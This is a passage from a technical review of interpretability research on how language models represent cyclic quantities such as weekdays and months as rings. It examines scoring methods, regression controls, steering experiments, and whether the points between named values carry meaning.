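The mean circular error suits any feature with one quantity that wraps around. For a quantity that doesn't wrap, such as the character count, the ordinary average error is the equivalent. $R^2$ is more useful when the curve twists through several dimensions and no single angle describes it. The circular correlation is convenient when only the order matters, and its sign shows whether the predicted direction is reversed. Otherwise it adds little, because it equals the aligned $R^2$ when the days are equally common and the errors don't depend on the day.

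$R^2$ also falls when the ring's radius varies, as it does with intensity. If the radius has a standard deviation of 30% of its average and varies independently of the day, even perfectly predicted angles give an $R^2$ of $1/(1 + 0.3^2) \approx 0.92$. Rescaling the measured points to the same distance from the centre removes this effect.

$R^2$ is not very sensitive to spacing. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Spokes, not a Ring* measured gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, where even spacing would give 51. If a day lies 8 degrees from its predicted position, its score drops by only about 0.02. An explanation with incorrect, even spacing would therefore score almost as well as one with the measured angles. The error in degrees would show the difference more clearly.

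*Sky sphere representation in language models* reports both $R^2$ and angular error. Berdnikov and Liokumovich gave seven open models 25 prompts about each of 188 stars, constellations and other objects, such as "the closest constellation to X is". They predicted each object's position in the sky with a regression fitted on all the other objects. In all but one model, the best $R^2$ was between 0.65 and 0.85, and the lowest median angular error was between 12 and 21 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for random points on a sphere. The angular error is also easy to compare with the size of a constellation, which typically has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees.

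### Regression and shape comparison in existing work

Engels and colleagues' "explanation via regression" is the closest precedent for predicting activations from a description. The researcher writes down functions of the input, such as "the starting day is Monday" or the sine and cosine of the day's angle, and fits a linear regression from these functions to the activations. They then plot the remaining errors, look for a pattern, add a function to capture it, and repeat.

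Regression helped reveal how Mistral 7B represents the answer to "Two days from Monday is". The leading principal components showed no visible circle for the answer day. Subtracting everything that separate functions of the starting day and the duration could explain left a remainder at layer 25 in which the answer days formed a clear circle.

The same regressions show how extra functions can raise $R^2$ by chance. Adding seven functions for the answer day raised $R^2$ from 0.39 to 0.73 for one attention head in layer 28, and from 0.53 to 0.63 for a head in layer 21. With 49 prompts there are 49 degrees of freedom. The starting days and durations use 13 of them, and the answer day uses six more. If $R^2$ is computed on the same prompts used for fitting, arbitrary functions that use six degrees of freedom would explain a sixth of the remaining variance on average, which is 0.10 for the first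 head and 0.08 for the second. The rise of 0.34 in layer 28 is well above this, but the rise of 0.10 in layer 21 is about what chance would produce. That agrees with the conclusion of Engels and colleagues that attention heads before layer 25 do not carry the answer.

The shape comparison of Tiblias and colleagues also uses regression. Their method converts the distances that a shape implies into a set of ideal points, one for each labelled text, then fits a linear map from the activations to those points, with a small penalty on large coefficients. For Llama-3.2-3B, the map has 3,072 coefficients for each of three output dimensions, but the researchers used at most 500 activations to search for a shape. The map could therefore match almost any labels on its training texts, so only the stress on held-out texts is informative.

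The reported score is minus the logarithm of the stress, so higher is better. For calendar dates in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, the circle scored 2.27, the semicircle 2.15, the straight line 1.85 and unordered clusters 0.46. The clusters clearly fit poorly, but the circle and the semicircle have similar scores.

To separate such near-ties, Tiblias and colleagues ran ten-fold cross-validation five times and then drew 500 bootstrap samples, which are datasets made by resampling the original. The circle's lead was statistically significant, but this is less conclusive than it sounds because drawing more bootstrap samples shrinks the standard error without adding any data. If their standard errors are standard deviations divided by the square root of 500, the two scores have standard deviations of about 0.09 and 0.13 across samples, similar to the 0.12 gap between them. The circle might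 still score better consistently when the two are compared within each sample.

The best of the seven shapes can also be a poor fit. The circle was the best shape for times of day in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, but shuffling the labels lowered its score by only 0.07, to 0.98, compared with a drop of 2.08 for dates in the same model. Tiblias and colleagues note that the method did not recover a well-organised shape for times of day at the end of the prompt, although there was one earlier in the text.

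Labels with few values are another difficulty. When the question only distinguished warm months from cold ones, six of the seven shapes had identical scores, since any shape can fit two points. The seventh, the circle, failed because the two labels were 0 and 1, which are the same point on a full turn. Similarly, dividing weekday numbers by 6 to make them run from 0 to 1 would put Sunday and Monday at the same point, so the divisor has to be 7.

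All these shapes come from a list that the researchers wrote in advance. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, lets the data determine the curve. For a quantity $v$, such as a release year, the method looks for a function $f(v)$ that a linear function of the activation $x$ can predict:

$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b}\ \sum_i \big(f(v_i) - w^\top x_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda_w \lVert w \rVert^2 + \lambda_f \int f''(v)^2\, dv$$

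The function must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, otherwise $f = 0$ would be a perfect solution. The last term penalises sharp bends, and the data determine the strength of both penalties. The method then finds more functions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A second regression finds the direction that the model uses for each function, and together the directions trace out the curve.

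Modell applied this to 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020 and to 17,381 places in the United States, using half of each set for fitting and half for testing. In layer 16 of Llama 2-7b, the method found a curve for time. After a rotation that made the functions easier to read, five of them corresponded to different decades, with test $R^2$ values between 0.34 and 0.44.

For a position score, this kind of fit is most useful as an upper reference point. It shows how well a smooth function of the true year can predict positions, so a researcher can see how far an explanation falls short. The fit needs a lot of data, and Modell suggests that large models might require tens of thousands of examples. It is unsuitable for scoring the explanation itself, because the method would learn the shape of the curve from the data, and an explanation that only named the quantity could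 score well.

A fair comparison between simple and flexible shapes must penalize flexibility. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, used the Bayesian evidence, which averages how well a shape fits over all the ways of orienting, stretching and flattening it. A flexible shape scores poorly if only a few of these ways match the data. To count as supported, a shape had to beat a smooth cubic curve by 5 in log evidence, or odds of about 150 to 1. The threshold was 10 for quantities with six or fewer values, so the threshold of 5 would apply to the seven days of the week.

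One study examined how three open models (GPT-J 6B, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) add and multiply numbers from 0 to 99. A circle had the highest evidence in only 4 of 1,457 fits. A "ribbon", a helix whose radius changes with the value, had the highest evidence in 1,208 fits, and a torus did in 230. This makes sense for numbers up to 99, because the number keeps growing while its last digit repeats. Comparing a circle only with chance would not have shown that a richer shape fits better.

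The evidence is less reliable when there are many texts but few values. The method treats each arithmetic problem as a separate observation, but the last digit has only ten values, so there are only ten average positions to fit. A shape that matches those averages slightly better can accumulate a very large lead across thousands of problems. For the main arithmetic quantities, the median lead over the cubic curve was 10,866 units in the comparisons with the strongest support, so a threshold of 5 hardly constrained the results. This may partly explain why the more flexible shapes won so often.

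Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a shape belongs to the labelled quantity or to a related one. They removed the directions for related quantities from the activations and fitted the shapes again. In 81% of 1,330 cases, the shape's lead over the cubic curve did not increase, and they classified the shape as inherited from a related quantity. For instance, the last digit of a product depends entirely on the product of the two last digits, so its shape could come from that product. A good position score could have the same problem, because the simulator may succeed using a quantity that is only correlated with the one the model represents.

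### When the regression does the explaining

Suppose the explanation is only "names of weekdays", and the simulator returns the name of the day in each text. A regression that fits a separate point for each day will learn from the fitting texts where Monday, Tuesday and the rest lie, and it will then predict positions for the held-out texts almost perfectly. The explanation will score well even though the arrangement of the days came from the regression. Held-out texts don't expose the problem, because they are about the same seven days.

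Less obvious kinds of flexibility in the regression can also give a wrong explanation a high score. Suppose the measured positions of the days of the week form a perfect ring, but the explanation puts the days in a random order. If the regression can apply any linear map to the sine and cosine of the predicted angle, the average $R^2$ over all orders is 1/3. If it can also use the sine and cosine of twice the angle, the average is 2/3. Adding the sine and cosine of three times the angle makes $R^2$ equal to 1 for every order.

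The position score uses a regression from two predicted coordinates to the measured ones, so it has few coefficients. A probe runs the regression in the other direction, from the activation to the labels. The circular probe of Engels and colleagues maps five principal components to two coordinates, so it fits ten coefficients to only 14 numbers, two for each of the seven days. If the averages for the seven days span all five components, such a probe can fit a randomly chosen order of the days around a ring with an average $R^2$ of 5/6. The probe's success is therefore weak evidence of calendar order. The better evidence is that the ring was visible in principal components computed without day labels, and that moving the activation around it changed the model's answers.

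The sky regression has much more data relative to its number of coefficients. It uses 27 coefficients to map eight principal components to three coordinates, and the 188 objects provide 564 coordinates. Berdnikov and Liokumovich also left out each object entirely before predicting its position. This kind of split is also right for weekdays, where the researcher fits the alignment on six days, predicts the seventh, and repeats this for each day.

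The next table shows how several descriptions would score on a perfect, evenly spaced weekday ring. In the third column, the fitting and test texts cover the same seven days. In the last column, the fitting texts leave out the day to be predicted.

| Description | Free numbers | $R^2$, same days | $R^2$, each day left out in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring in calendar order | 4, plus reflection | 1.00 | 1.00 |
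| Straight line from Monday to Sunday | 4 | 0.33 | −0.57 |
| Smooth cubic curve from Monday to Sunday | 8 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| Unordered categories | 14 | 1.00 | −0.36 |

The cubic curve does not wrap around, but it can bend almost back to its starting point, so it fits the ring nearly as well as the circle does. When fitted to every day except Sunday, the cubic curve misses Sunday by 1.35 times the ring's radius, because its ends don't have to meet. A high $R^2$ on the days used to fit the curve therefore can't establish that the scale wraps around.

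Unordered categories show how well a description without any order can score when whole days are left out of the training set, since the best guess for an unseen day is then the average of the others. If the same days appear in both the training and test sets, the categories give the highest score that any explanation based only on the day could reach. *Spokes, not a Ring* tested Llama-3.1-8B on short sentences combining a day with a clock time and found that differences between weekdays accounted for 96% of the variance in the ring's plane. An explanation based only on the day could therefore score at most about 0.96 on those sentences, and 0.90 would be close to the maximum.

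The stress comparison by Tiblias and colleagues needs an adjustment before it can include unordered categories for weekdays. Their method treats all such categories as equally far apart, but they used three dimensions, where at most four points can be equally far apart. Seven days would need six dimensions. A comparison in three dimensions would make unordered categories look worse than they are, so a ring could score better only because of the limit on dimensions.

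Researchers should therefore fix the number of free parameters before they see any scores, and give every competing description the same number where possible. The straight line and the ring in the table have the same number of free parameters, so the gap between 0.33 and 1 is due only to their shape.

### Controls for the explanation and for the search

Even with a strict alignment, the simulator may succeed because of prior knowledge, since a simulator given only the label "names of weekdays" will probably use calendar order anyway. The longer explanation's contribution is its score minus the plain label's score under the same procedure. That difference may be close to zero for weekdays, so the comparison would be more informative for a feature such as emotions.

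We could also test the simulator with a deliberately false explanation, such as that the days lie around the ring in alphabetical order, starting with Friday, Monday and Saturday. If the simulator follows this explanation and the real ring is in calendar order, the aligned $R^2$ should be 0.22. If the score is still close to 1, the simulator isn't using the explanation. Small mistakes in the order are harder to detect. Swapping Tuesday and Wednesday leaves an $R^2$ of 0.80, so a fairly high score doesn't guarantee that every day is in the right place.

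Shuffled labels are a common control, but what they test depends on how the researcher shuffles them. Shuffling the day labels among individual texts gives each label a mixture of days, so any feature that responds differently to different days will score better than the control. This shows that the feature depends on the day, but not that it places the days in the right order. To test the order, the researcher has to relabel whole days, for example by labeling all the Tuesday texts as Friday, and refit the alignment each time.

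Seven days have only 360 circular orders, so the researcher can try all of them. If the order in the explanation scores higher than the other 359, the probability of that happening by chance is 1/360, or about 0.003. Running 1,000 shuffles, the number Kumar and colleagues used to decide which directions to keep, would not make this result any stronger.

Researchers can also repeat the test on a copy of the model with random weights. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a linear probe can recover many properties of the input from untrained networks. If the position score were just as high on the random copy, it would reflect the input and the architecture rather than something the model learned.

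A probability of 1/360 is only meaningful for a group that the researcher chose in advance. In a search through 1,000 groups of seven points in random order, about three would show calendar order by chance, and the probability of finding at least one is 94%. Engels and colleagues divided the GPT-2 latents into 1,000 clusters, but few of these would respond to all seven weekdays, so far fewer than 1,000 could produce a false ring. Trying several layers, planes or clustering thresholds adds more chances of finding one. To correct for this, researchers can repeat the whole search for every relabelling of the days, keep the best score each time, and compare the real result with those best scores.

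Calendar order by itself is far stronger evidence for the month circle than for the weekday ring. Twelve points have almost 20 million distinct circular orders, so a search through 1,000 random groups would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding one in calendar order.

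## Testing whether points between the named values mean anything

A position score for the weekday ring covers only the seven points where the named days lie. Any smooth curve through those points also crosses the gaps between them, even if the model never uses those gaps. Describing the ring as tracking time continuously is therefore an extra claim. If it is right, some inputs should produce activations between the days, and moving an activation into a gap should change the model's behaviour to match an in-between value.

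### The case for a continuous ring

In Engels and colleagues' first plots, the days of the week sat at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. To test whether other points could fall in the gaps, they gave Mistral 7B phrases that combined "very early" or "very late" with each day, and projected the layer-30 activations onto the plane of the plain day names. Adding "very early" moved a day closer to the day before, and adding "very late" moved it closer to the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had similar effects. Engels and colleagues took this as a sign that the model can place intermediate times on the ring. However, their evidence is a plot, and they did not compare phrases unrelated to time or test whether the model uses the shift.

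In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) intervened on the ring instead. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?", averaged the layer-28 activations over all questions with the same answer, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, treating each as a list of probabilities for the seven days and for everything else. The outputs form a ring too, because a model that answers "Friday" gives most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday.

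The researchers then moved the activation from one day's average to another's in 50 steps. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability shifted steadily from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. Along a straight line between two days, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and sometimes words unrelated to weekdays became more likely than any day. The curved path scored 0.34 and the straight one 0.93 on a measure of how far the outputs strayed from the output curve. In the reverse experiment, the researchers searched for activations that would produce outputs along the output curve. The resulting paths followed the activation ring better than a straight line did, with an $R^2$ of 0.77 against 0.42.

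This is good evidence that the ring is the better route from one answer to another, but weaker evidence that the points between the days mean anything. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the answers will come in calendar order if each average makes the model name its own day. Wurgaft and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the two curves, but they measured those distances between the seven averages. Two evenly spaced rings with the days in the same order would have closely correlated distances regardless of what lay between the averages.

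The output curve is itself an interpolation through seven points. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a plain-language account of the study, describes seven clusters in a rough circle, both in the activations and in the outputs. An output that puts half its probability on Monday and half on Tuesday means that the model might name either day, not that it represents the midnight between them.

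### Seven stable regions

Diksha Gupta, Rieke Fruengel and Stefan Heimersheim tested the continuous reading directly in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They built the ring in the same way as Wurgaft and colleagues but steered much earlier in the model. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they changed the activation on the day name in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B and measured the effect at the full stop, mostly in layer 28. The new activation was

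$$x = a + \sigma(u) - c_s$$

where $a$ is the original activation, $c_s$ is the average for the day in the sentence, and $\sigma(u)$ is the point at position $u$ on the fitted curve. The intervention swaps the day's average for another point on the curve and leaves the sentence's other contributions in place.

Equal steps around the ring changed the model's output very little near each day and much more between days, so a plot of the total change looks like a staircase. This difference grew from layer to layer.

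The staircase bears on continuity because of earlier research on stable regions. Activations that a model produces on ordinary text tend to lie where small changes have little effect, with sharp boundaries between one such region and the next. If a point between Monday and Tuesday were an ordinary activation, it should be about as stable as Monday itself. To check, Gupta and colleagues computed how strongly every entry $r_i$ of the later activation responds to every entry $x_j$ of the steered one, and combined the responses into one number:

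$$\lVert J \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \left(\frac{\partial r_i}{\partial x_j}\right)^2}$$

They mapped this sensitivity over the ring and the area around it. Sensitivity is low in seven regions, one at each day, which extend outward past the ring like spokes.

The pattern's strength depends on the direction of the change. For small moves along the ring, Llama was 3.71 times as sensitive at points between the days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.68 in Mistral 7B and 1.34 in GPT-2 XL. When all directions count equally, as in the formula, the ratios drop to 1.12 in Llama, 1.30 in Mistral 7B and 1.01 in GPT-2 XL. On this broader measure, the spokes are modest in Llama and absent in GPT-2 XL, so most of the evidence for them comes from movement along the ring.

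A staircase might also arise because the vocabulary contains seven day names and no words for the points between them. The test sentences reduce this risk because the seven names together have only a 2.1% chance of coming next, compared with 74% in the arithmetic questions. Gupta and colleagues also removed the day names from the output, which made the signal much weaker but left its seven peaks. The words whose scores followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were not day names, so the names strengthen the pattern but don't fully explain it.

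### Looking for inputs that fill the gaps

Sensitivity is an indirect measure, so Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs that would land between the days. They first varied the time of day, using sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]" with 22 clock hours. If the ring were continuous, 24 hours would span the gap between days, about 51 degrees, and the hours would spread about 25 degrees to either side of the day's average position. The largest shift they measured was 6.3 degrees, equivalent to about three hours on that scale and far less than the 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days.

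The small shifts went in the direction that Engels and colleagues had reported, with early hours closer to the previous day and late hours closer to the next. But phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the position by similar amounts. Llama does represent the hour, but almost entirely outside the plane of the ring, where 99.8% of the variation among the hourly averages lay.

They then tested whether the small shift affects the model's predictions. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the activation on the day name up to halfway towards the next or previous day, and calculated the predicted hour from the probabilities the model gave to 625 ways of writing a time. If the ring were continuous, moving halfway would represent a shift of twelve hours, but the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the activation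 the same distance in a random direction changed it by less than 0.03 hours.

The researchers also took the average difference between late and early times, removed the part along the ring, and steered by the same amount along the remainder. This moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. Without this comparison, the null result might have meant only that the intervention was too small or in the wrong place.

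Points between two days might instead represent doubt about which day is meant. To test this, Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", covering all 21 pairs of days and five levels of confidence. As the balance between the two days became more even, the activations moved inward along the spoke of one of them. For pairs two days apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest spoke stayed about the same. When the prompt favoured the other day, most activations lay along that day's spoke.

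The individual points form two clusters, which averaging would have hidden. The midpoint of the Monday and Wednesday positions lies in the direction of Tuesday, at 62% of the radius, so the average of a mixture of Monday-like and Wednesday-like activations would look like a representation of Tuesday. However, the spokes for neighbouring days are too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly, so this experiment is least informative about the gaps between neighbouring days, which matter most for continuity.

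Ordinary text might still contain something the prompts missed. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 web excerpts that end in a day name, used about a third of them to find the ring's plane, and examined the rest. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 ring radii, not much less than the 0.90 radii between neighbouring days, so the gaps between days look well filled at first sight.

To find out where the scatter came from, they replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. This removes any shift that all seven days share, but not a rotation, because rotating a ring about its centre does not move its average. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and seven distinct clusters appeared, all with the same orientation. Context had shifted the whole ring, and this shift accounts for about 87% of the squared scatter.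 If the remaining scatter is equal in both directions of the plane, the midpoint between two adjacent days is nearly three standard deviations from either, and few activations would reach it.

Gupta and colleagues don't regard the sensitivity map as conclusive. Nobody knows what causes stable regions, or whether low sensitivity reliably marks the activations a model produces naturally. The high sensitivity in the gaps might also come from the particular curve they fitted. And because language has names for the seven days but none for the points between them, the days of the week may be unusually likely to form separate states. Their searches for in-between inputs used Llama, whereas Engels and colleagues saw the time-of-day shift in Mistral. Even so, none of the three kinds of input filled the gaps, and the steering test included a comparison that worked, so the evidence in Llama clearly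 favours seven separate positions.

### Why steering looks smooth in late layers

Gupta and colleagues reproduced the smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues observed. The two teams' results differed because they steered in different places. A question such as "What day is two days after Monday?" involves two rings, one on the word "Monday" and one at the end of the prompt, where the model prepares its answer. Steering on the word gave the right new answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never from layer 22 on. Steering at the end of the prompt did nothing before layer 18 and worked 83% of the time by layer 31. On these questions, sweeping around the ring on "Monday" in layer 2 changed the output in steps, while sweeping around the ring at the end of the prompt in layer 28 changed it smoothly.

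With only a few layers left, the model turns the activation almost directly into a score for each possible next word. If $s$ is the score for Tuesday minus the score for Monday, Tuesday's share of their combined probability is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

This share rises smoothly with $s$ even in a model that represents only whole days. Late-layer steering therefore shows only that the activation controls the answer and that the ring is a good path between answers. Steering in an early layer is a stricter test of whether points between days mean anything, because the later layers must process the altered activation. In Llama, they pulled it towards one day or the other.

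### Whether the model computes with the circle

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B adds in base 10 rather than by rotating around the ring of days. Points between the days would have an obvious use if the model added two days to Monday by turning two-sevenths of the way around the ring. For a question such as "What month is six months after August?", the model combines the two inputs at the last token in layer 18. A circle for the answer can't be found reliably at that token until layers 22 to 25, after the sum is complete.

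To identify what the model represents at layer 18, the researchers took the part of the activation that carries the sum in one prompt and copied it into another prompt. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months often made the model answer "February", the month that 14 corresponds to. Copying in the other direction, from the August question into an addition problem, made it answer 14. Over 60% of these month-to-number transfers gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. The model also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September and would be the same point on a month ring.

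Most of this computation happens in 28 neurons in layer 18. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that part of the layer cut it only to 86%. These 28 neurons use circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers and are unrelated to the seven-day week.

The circle interventions of Engels and colleagues are compatible with this account, because moving the starting day around the ring would change the answer in any model that reads the day there and adds later, whether by rotation or in base 10. If the ring stores a whole day for later conversion into a number, the points between days need not mean anything. Feucht and colleagues studied only forward addition in one model, so a different model or task might still use the ring's geometry more directly. They also did not work out how the model converts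 14 back into February.

A broader test adds noise to a subspace and checks whether performance drops. In *Shape Happens*, another version of the paper by Tiblias and colleagues, adding noise to the subspace of a temporal feature lowered accuracy on reasoning questions from 81% to 45%, while adding noise to a random subspace changed it by about half a percentage point. This shows that the model relies on something in the temporal feature's subspace. But noise would lower accuracy just as much if the subspace contained seven separate clusters instead of a continuous ring, so the test can't distinguish between them.

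### How word statistics produce circles

If the model doesn't add by rotation, the statistics of text offer another explanation for the ring. "January" appears near "February" and "December" more often than near "August". In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoencoder to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia text. The network had no calendar task, but its directions for the twelve months formed a circle in the right order. The months formed a circle in the same order in the raw word lists when the researchers projected them onto their two leading principal components. Arranging related words close together saves capacity, since the presence of "December" then helps to reconstruct "Christmas". When the autoencoder had enough capacity, the directions for the months became nearly perpendicular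 to one another and the circle disappeared.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle mathematically. They assume that how often two months $i$ and $j$ appear together depends only on the number of months between them:

$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\, C(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j)$$

Here $P_i$ is how common month $i$ is overall, and $C$ falls as the distance grows. In a table of these values, each row is the row above it shifted by one place, and the main patterns of variation in any such table are sine and cosine waves. Simple word-embedding models learn exactly these patterns, so month number $q$ receives the coordinates

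$$\big(a_1\cos\theta,\ a_1\sin\theta,\ a_2\cos 2\theta,\ a_2\sin 2\theta,\ \ldots\big), \qquad \theta = \frac{2\pi q}{12}$$

up to a common scale. The amplitudes $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ shrink as the waves get faster, at least when $C$ falls exponentially, as it roughly does for months. The slowest pair dominates, and on its own it traces a circle. The faster waves add ripples in further dimensions. The same formula accepts $q = 1.5$, but the derivation uses only the twelve named months, so it gives no evidence that a model has a use for that point.

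These results mean that seven or twelve separate words can form a ring in calendar order without an underlying continuous quantity. Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish presence-coding features, where a classifier can identify which word or property is present, from value-coding features, where a linear function of the activation gives a number. As an example of value coding, they trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so co-occurrence could not have produced a map. The network learned the coordinates because the task required them, and a linear probe fitted on some cities located the others with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

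Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a feature's shape matches the pattern of which words occur together. If it does, those statistics may be enough to explain the shape. This check is inconclusive for weekdays because, as Goodfire notes, "Monday" occurs most often with its neighbors, "Sunday" and "Tuesday". A ring from word statistics would have the same order as a ring that encodes time, and only inputs between the named days and interventions can distinguish them.

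Months are a better candidate for continuity than weekdays. Karkada and colleagues took a table of how often 25,000 words appear together in Wikipedia and deleted the counts for every pair of months. The months (leaving out "May") still formed a circle in the right order, because other seasonal words, such as "ski" and "beach", appear more often with some months than with others. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not. They explain this with a hidden variable for the time of year, on which every seasonal word has its own position, and some of those positions may well fall between two months. However, their theory covers models that give each word one fixed vector, so it doesn't predict where on the circle a language model places "late June" when the phrase appears in a sentence.

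### Quantities that vary more finely

Some curves have observed values nearly everywhere. For the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, ordinary text supplies every whole number along the curve. For release dates, Modell fitted a curve to about 210 songs, films and books per year, with dates recorded as decimal years. Adding vectors that trace this curve to Llama 2-7b's activations influenced the year it output for a work's release. There are thousands of activations between 1970 and 1980, so a continuous description is much safer here than for weekdays. However, the model outputs whole years, so the experiment can't show that a point for March 1975 differs usefully from one for October 1975.

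Points between named values are easier to interpret when the feature represents a continuous physical quantity. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a small network to predict video frames of a car in a valley, where the car can be at any position along the slope. They divided the positions into bins and fitted a curve through the average activations. A point between two bins still has a clear meaning because the car passes through the positions between them. When they moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted frames travelled smoothly up the hill. When they moved it along a straight line between the same endpoints, the car became blurred or ambiguous and then jumped.

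A researcher can't assume that a model represents a quantity continuously just because the quantity is continuous in the world. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* compares how three models with two to nine billion parameters represent bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers. The representations formed one-dimensional curves when the model could read the value from the current token. When it had to combine information from several positions or work out a meaning, they had more dimensions or no coherent order.

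### A protocol for testing the gaps

To test whether a feature is continuous, the researcher names a quantity that should vary between the named values, such as time of day for weekdays, and writes inputs that change it in small steps. Each input needs control phrases that have the same number of tokens but are unrelated to the quantity. For example, "notably dusty on Monday" is a control for "late night on Monday". The researcher measures the position on the ring at the day name's token, because in Llama the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size at later tokens, and then subtracts any shift of the whole ring.

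The next step is to steer along the ring in an early layer and measure an output that should follow the quantity, such as the predicted hour. Steering by the same amount in a random direction shows how much any disturbance of that size would change the output. Steering in a direction already known to affect the output, such as the late-minus-early direction, shows that the test can detect an effect.

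Testing the points between named values requires an output that can express values between them. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that recover concepts from activations, samples points along a fitted curve, steers the model with each, and checks whether the results are always valid examples of the concept and cover its full range. For days of the week, this would reveal a curve with points that don't produce a day. But a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday would pass if the model named either day, so a ring of seven separate states could get a perfect score.

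The ordinary position score is almost as forgiving. Suppose that every activation sits exactly at its day's point on an even ring, while the explanation wrongly claims that the position moves steadily through the day. On texts spread evenly over the 24 hours, the claim would cause an average error of a quarter of a day, yet $R^2$ would still be about 0.93. The researcher should therefore add a score for movement within each day:

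$$R^2_{\text{within}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_n (\Delta_n - \hat\Delta_n)^2}{\sum_n \Delta_n^2}$$

Here $\Delta_n$ is the measured angle of text $n$ from its day's average position, and $\hat\Delta_n$ is the angle that the explanation predicts. The alignment comes from the plain day names and stays fixed, because rescaling again could shrink a wrong prediction until it fitted. An explanation that predicts no movement within a day scores 0. If the real shifts were proportional to the time of day but reached only 6.3 degrees, an explanation that predicted they would reach 25.7 degrees would score about −8.5.

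The results then determine both the text and its score:

| Result | Wording | Position score |
|---|---|---|
| In-between inputs move the position no more than the control phrases do | Separate positions in a stated order, with no claim about the gaps | Use the named values only, and round the simulator's answers to the nearest one |
| In-between inputs move it more than the controls, but early steering has no matching effect | Position also varies with the finer quantity, with no claim that the model uses this | Report the within-day score separately |
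| In-between inputs move it more than the controls, and early steering changes the matching output gradually and more than a random direction does | Position tracks the quantity continuously over the tested range | Score in-between texts as well, and withhold some in-between values from the explainer |
| Only late-layer steering is smooth | No change | No change |

For the weekday ring in Llama-3.1-8B, the results match the top row. A revised explanation, again constructed for illustration, could read:

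> The feature is active on words that name a day of the week. The seven days have separate positions around a ring, in calendar order and 44 to 60 degrees apart. The time of day hardly changes the position, and the points between two days have no known meaning. The surrounding text can shift the whole ring but does not change the order of the days.

The month ring needs its own test before its explanation can cover the points between months. "Late June" and "early July" would serve as in-between inputs, with "rainy June" as a control. After early steering, the test could measure which date within the month the model predicts.

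## Testing whether people understand the geometry

The scores described so far use a language model to read the explanation and predict where a text falls. They don't show whether a person could do the same with the revised weekday explanation, for example by judging whether a sentence about Friday lies closer to one about Saturday or one about Tuesday. No published study seems to have tested this or given the same raters both curved features and single directions.

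People have mostly evaluated descriptions of single units. Feldhus and Kopf's survey lists seven studies in which people judged, for example, whether a description was correct, readable, plausible or faithful, or whether a unit responds to more than one concept. None of these judgments measures whether a reader can tell where an input falls within a feature. The closest evidence is a set of ratings of multidimensional regions. Psychological research on how people learn cycles and read circular charts is also relevant.

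### Ratings of regions and single latents

Shafran and colleagues compared their factor-analyzer regions with published sparse autoencoders. For each method, they took 50 activations from The Pile, a large public collection of text, and split each activation into parts. A region gives two parts, its centre and the activation's offset from that centre. An autoencoder gives one part for every active latent. The researchers labelled each part as interpretable or not and calculated the interpretable fraction:

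$$\mathrm{IF}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \lVert v_i \rVert}{\sum_i \lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $v_i$ is part $i$'s contribution to the reconstruction and $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of interpretable parts. If the centre has length 8, the offset has length 4 and only the centre is interpretable, the fraction is 8/12, or about 0.67.

The average was 0.96 for the regions and 0.29 for the autoencoders, each with a reported spread of 0.2. If that spread is the standard deviation across 50 activations, each average has a standard error of about 0.03, and the gap is far too large to come from the choice of activations.

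Graduate students in natural language processing rated the offsets. For each activation, they looked at the ten nearest points within the region and the ten farthest. They accepted the offset if the activation and its nearest points shared a concept that was absent or much weaker among the farthest points.

The autoencoders' latents faced a different test. Each had a description on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents, and it passed if this description was relevant to the text around the activation. A language model made these judgements, and the researchers compared it with graduate students on 100 annotations. The agreement was 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

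$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

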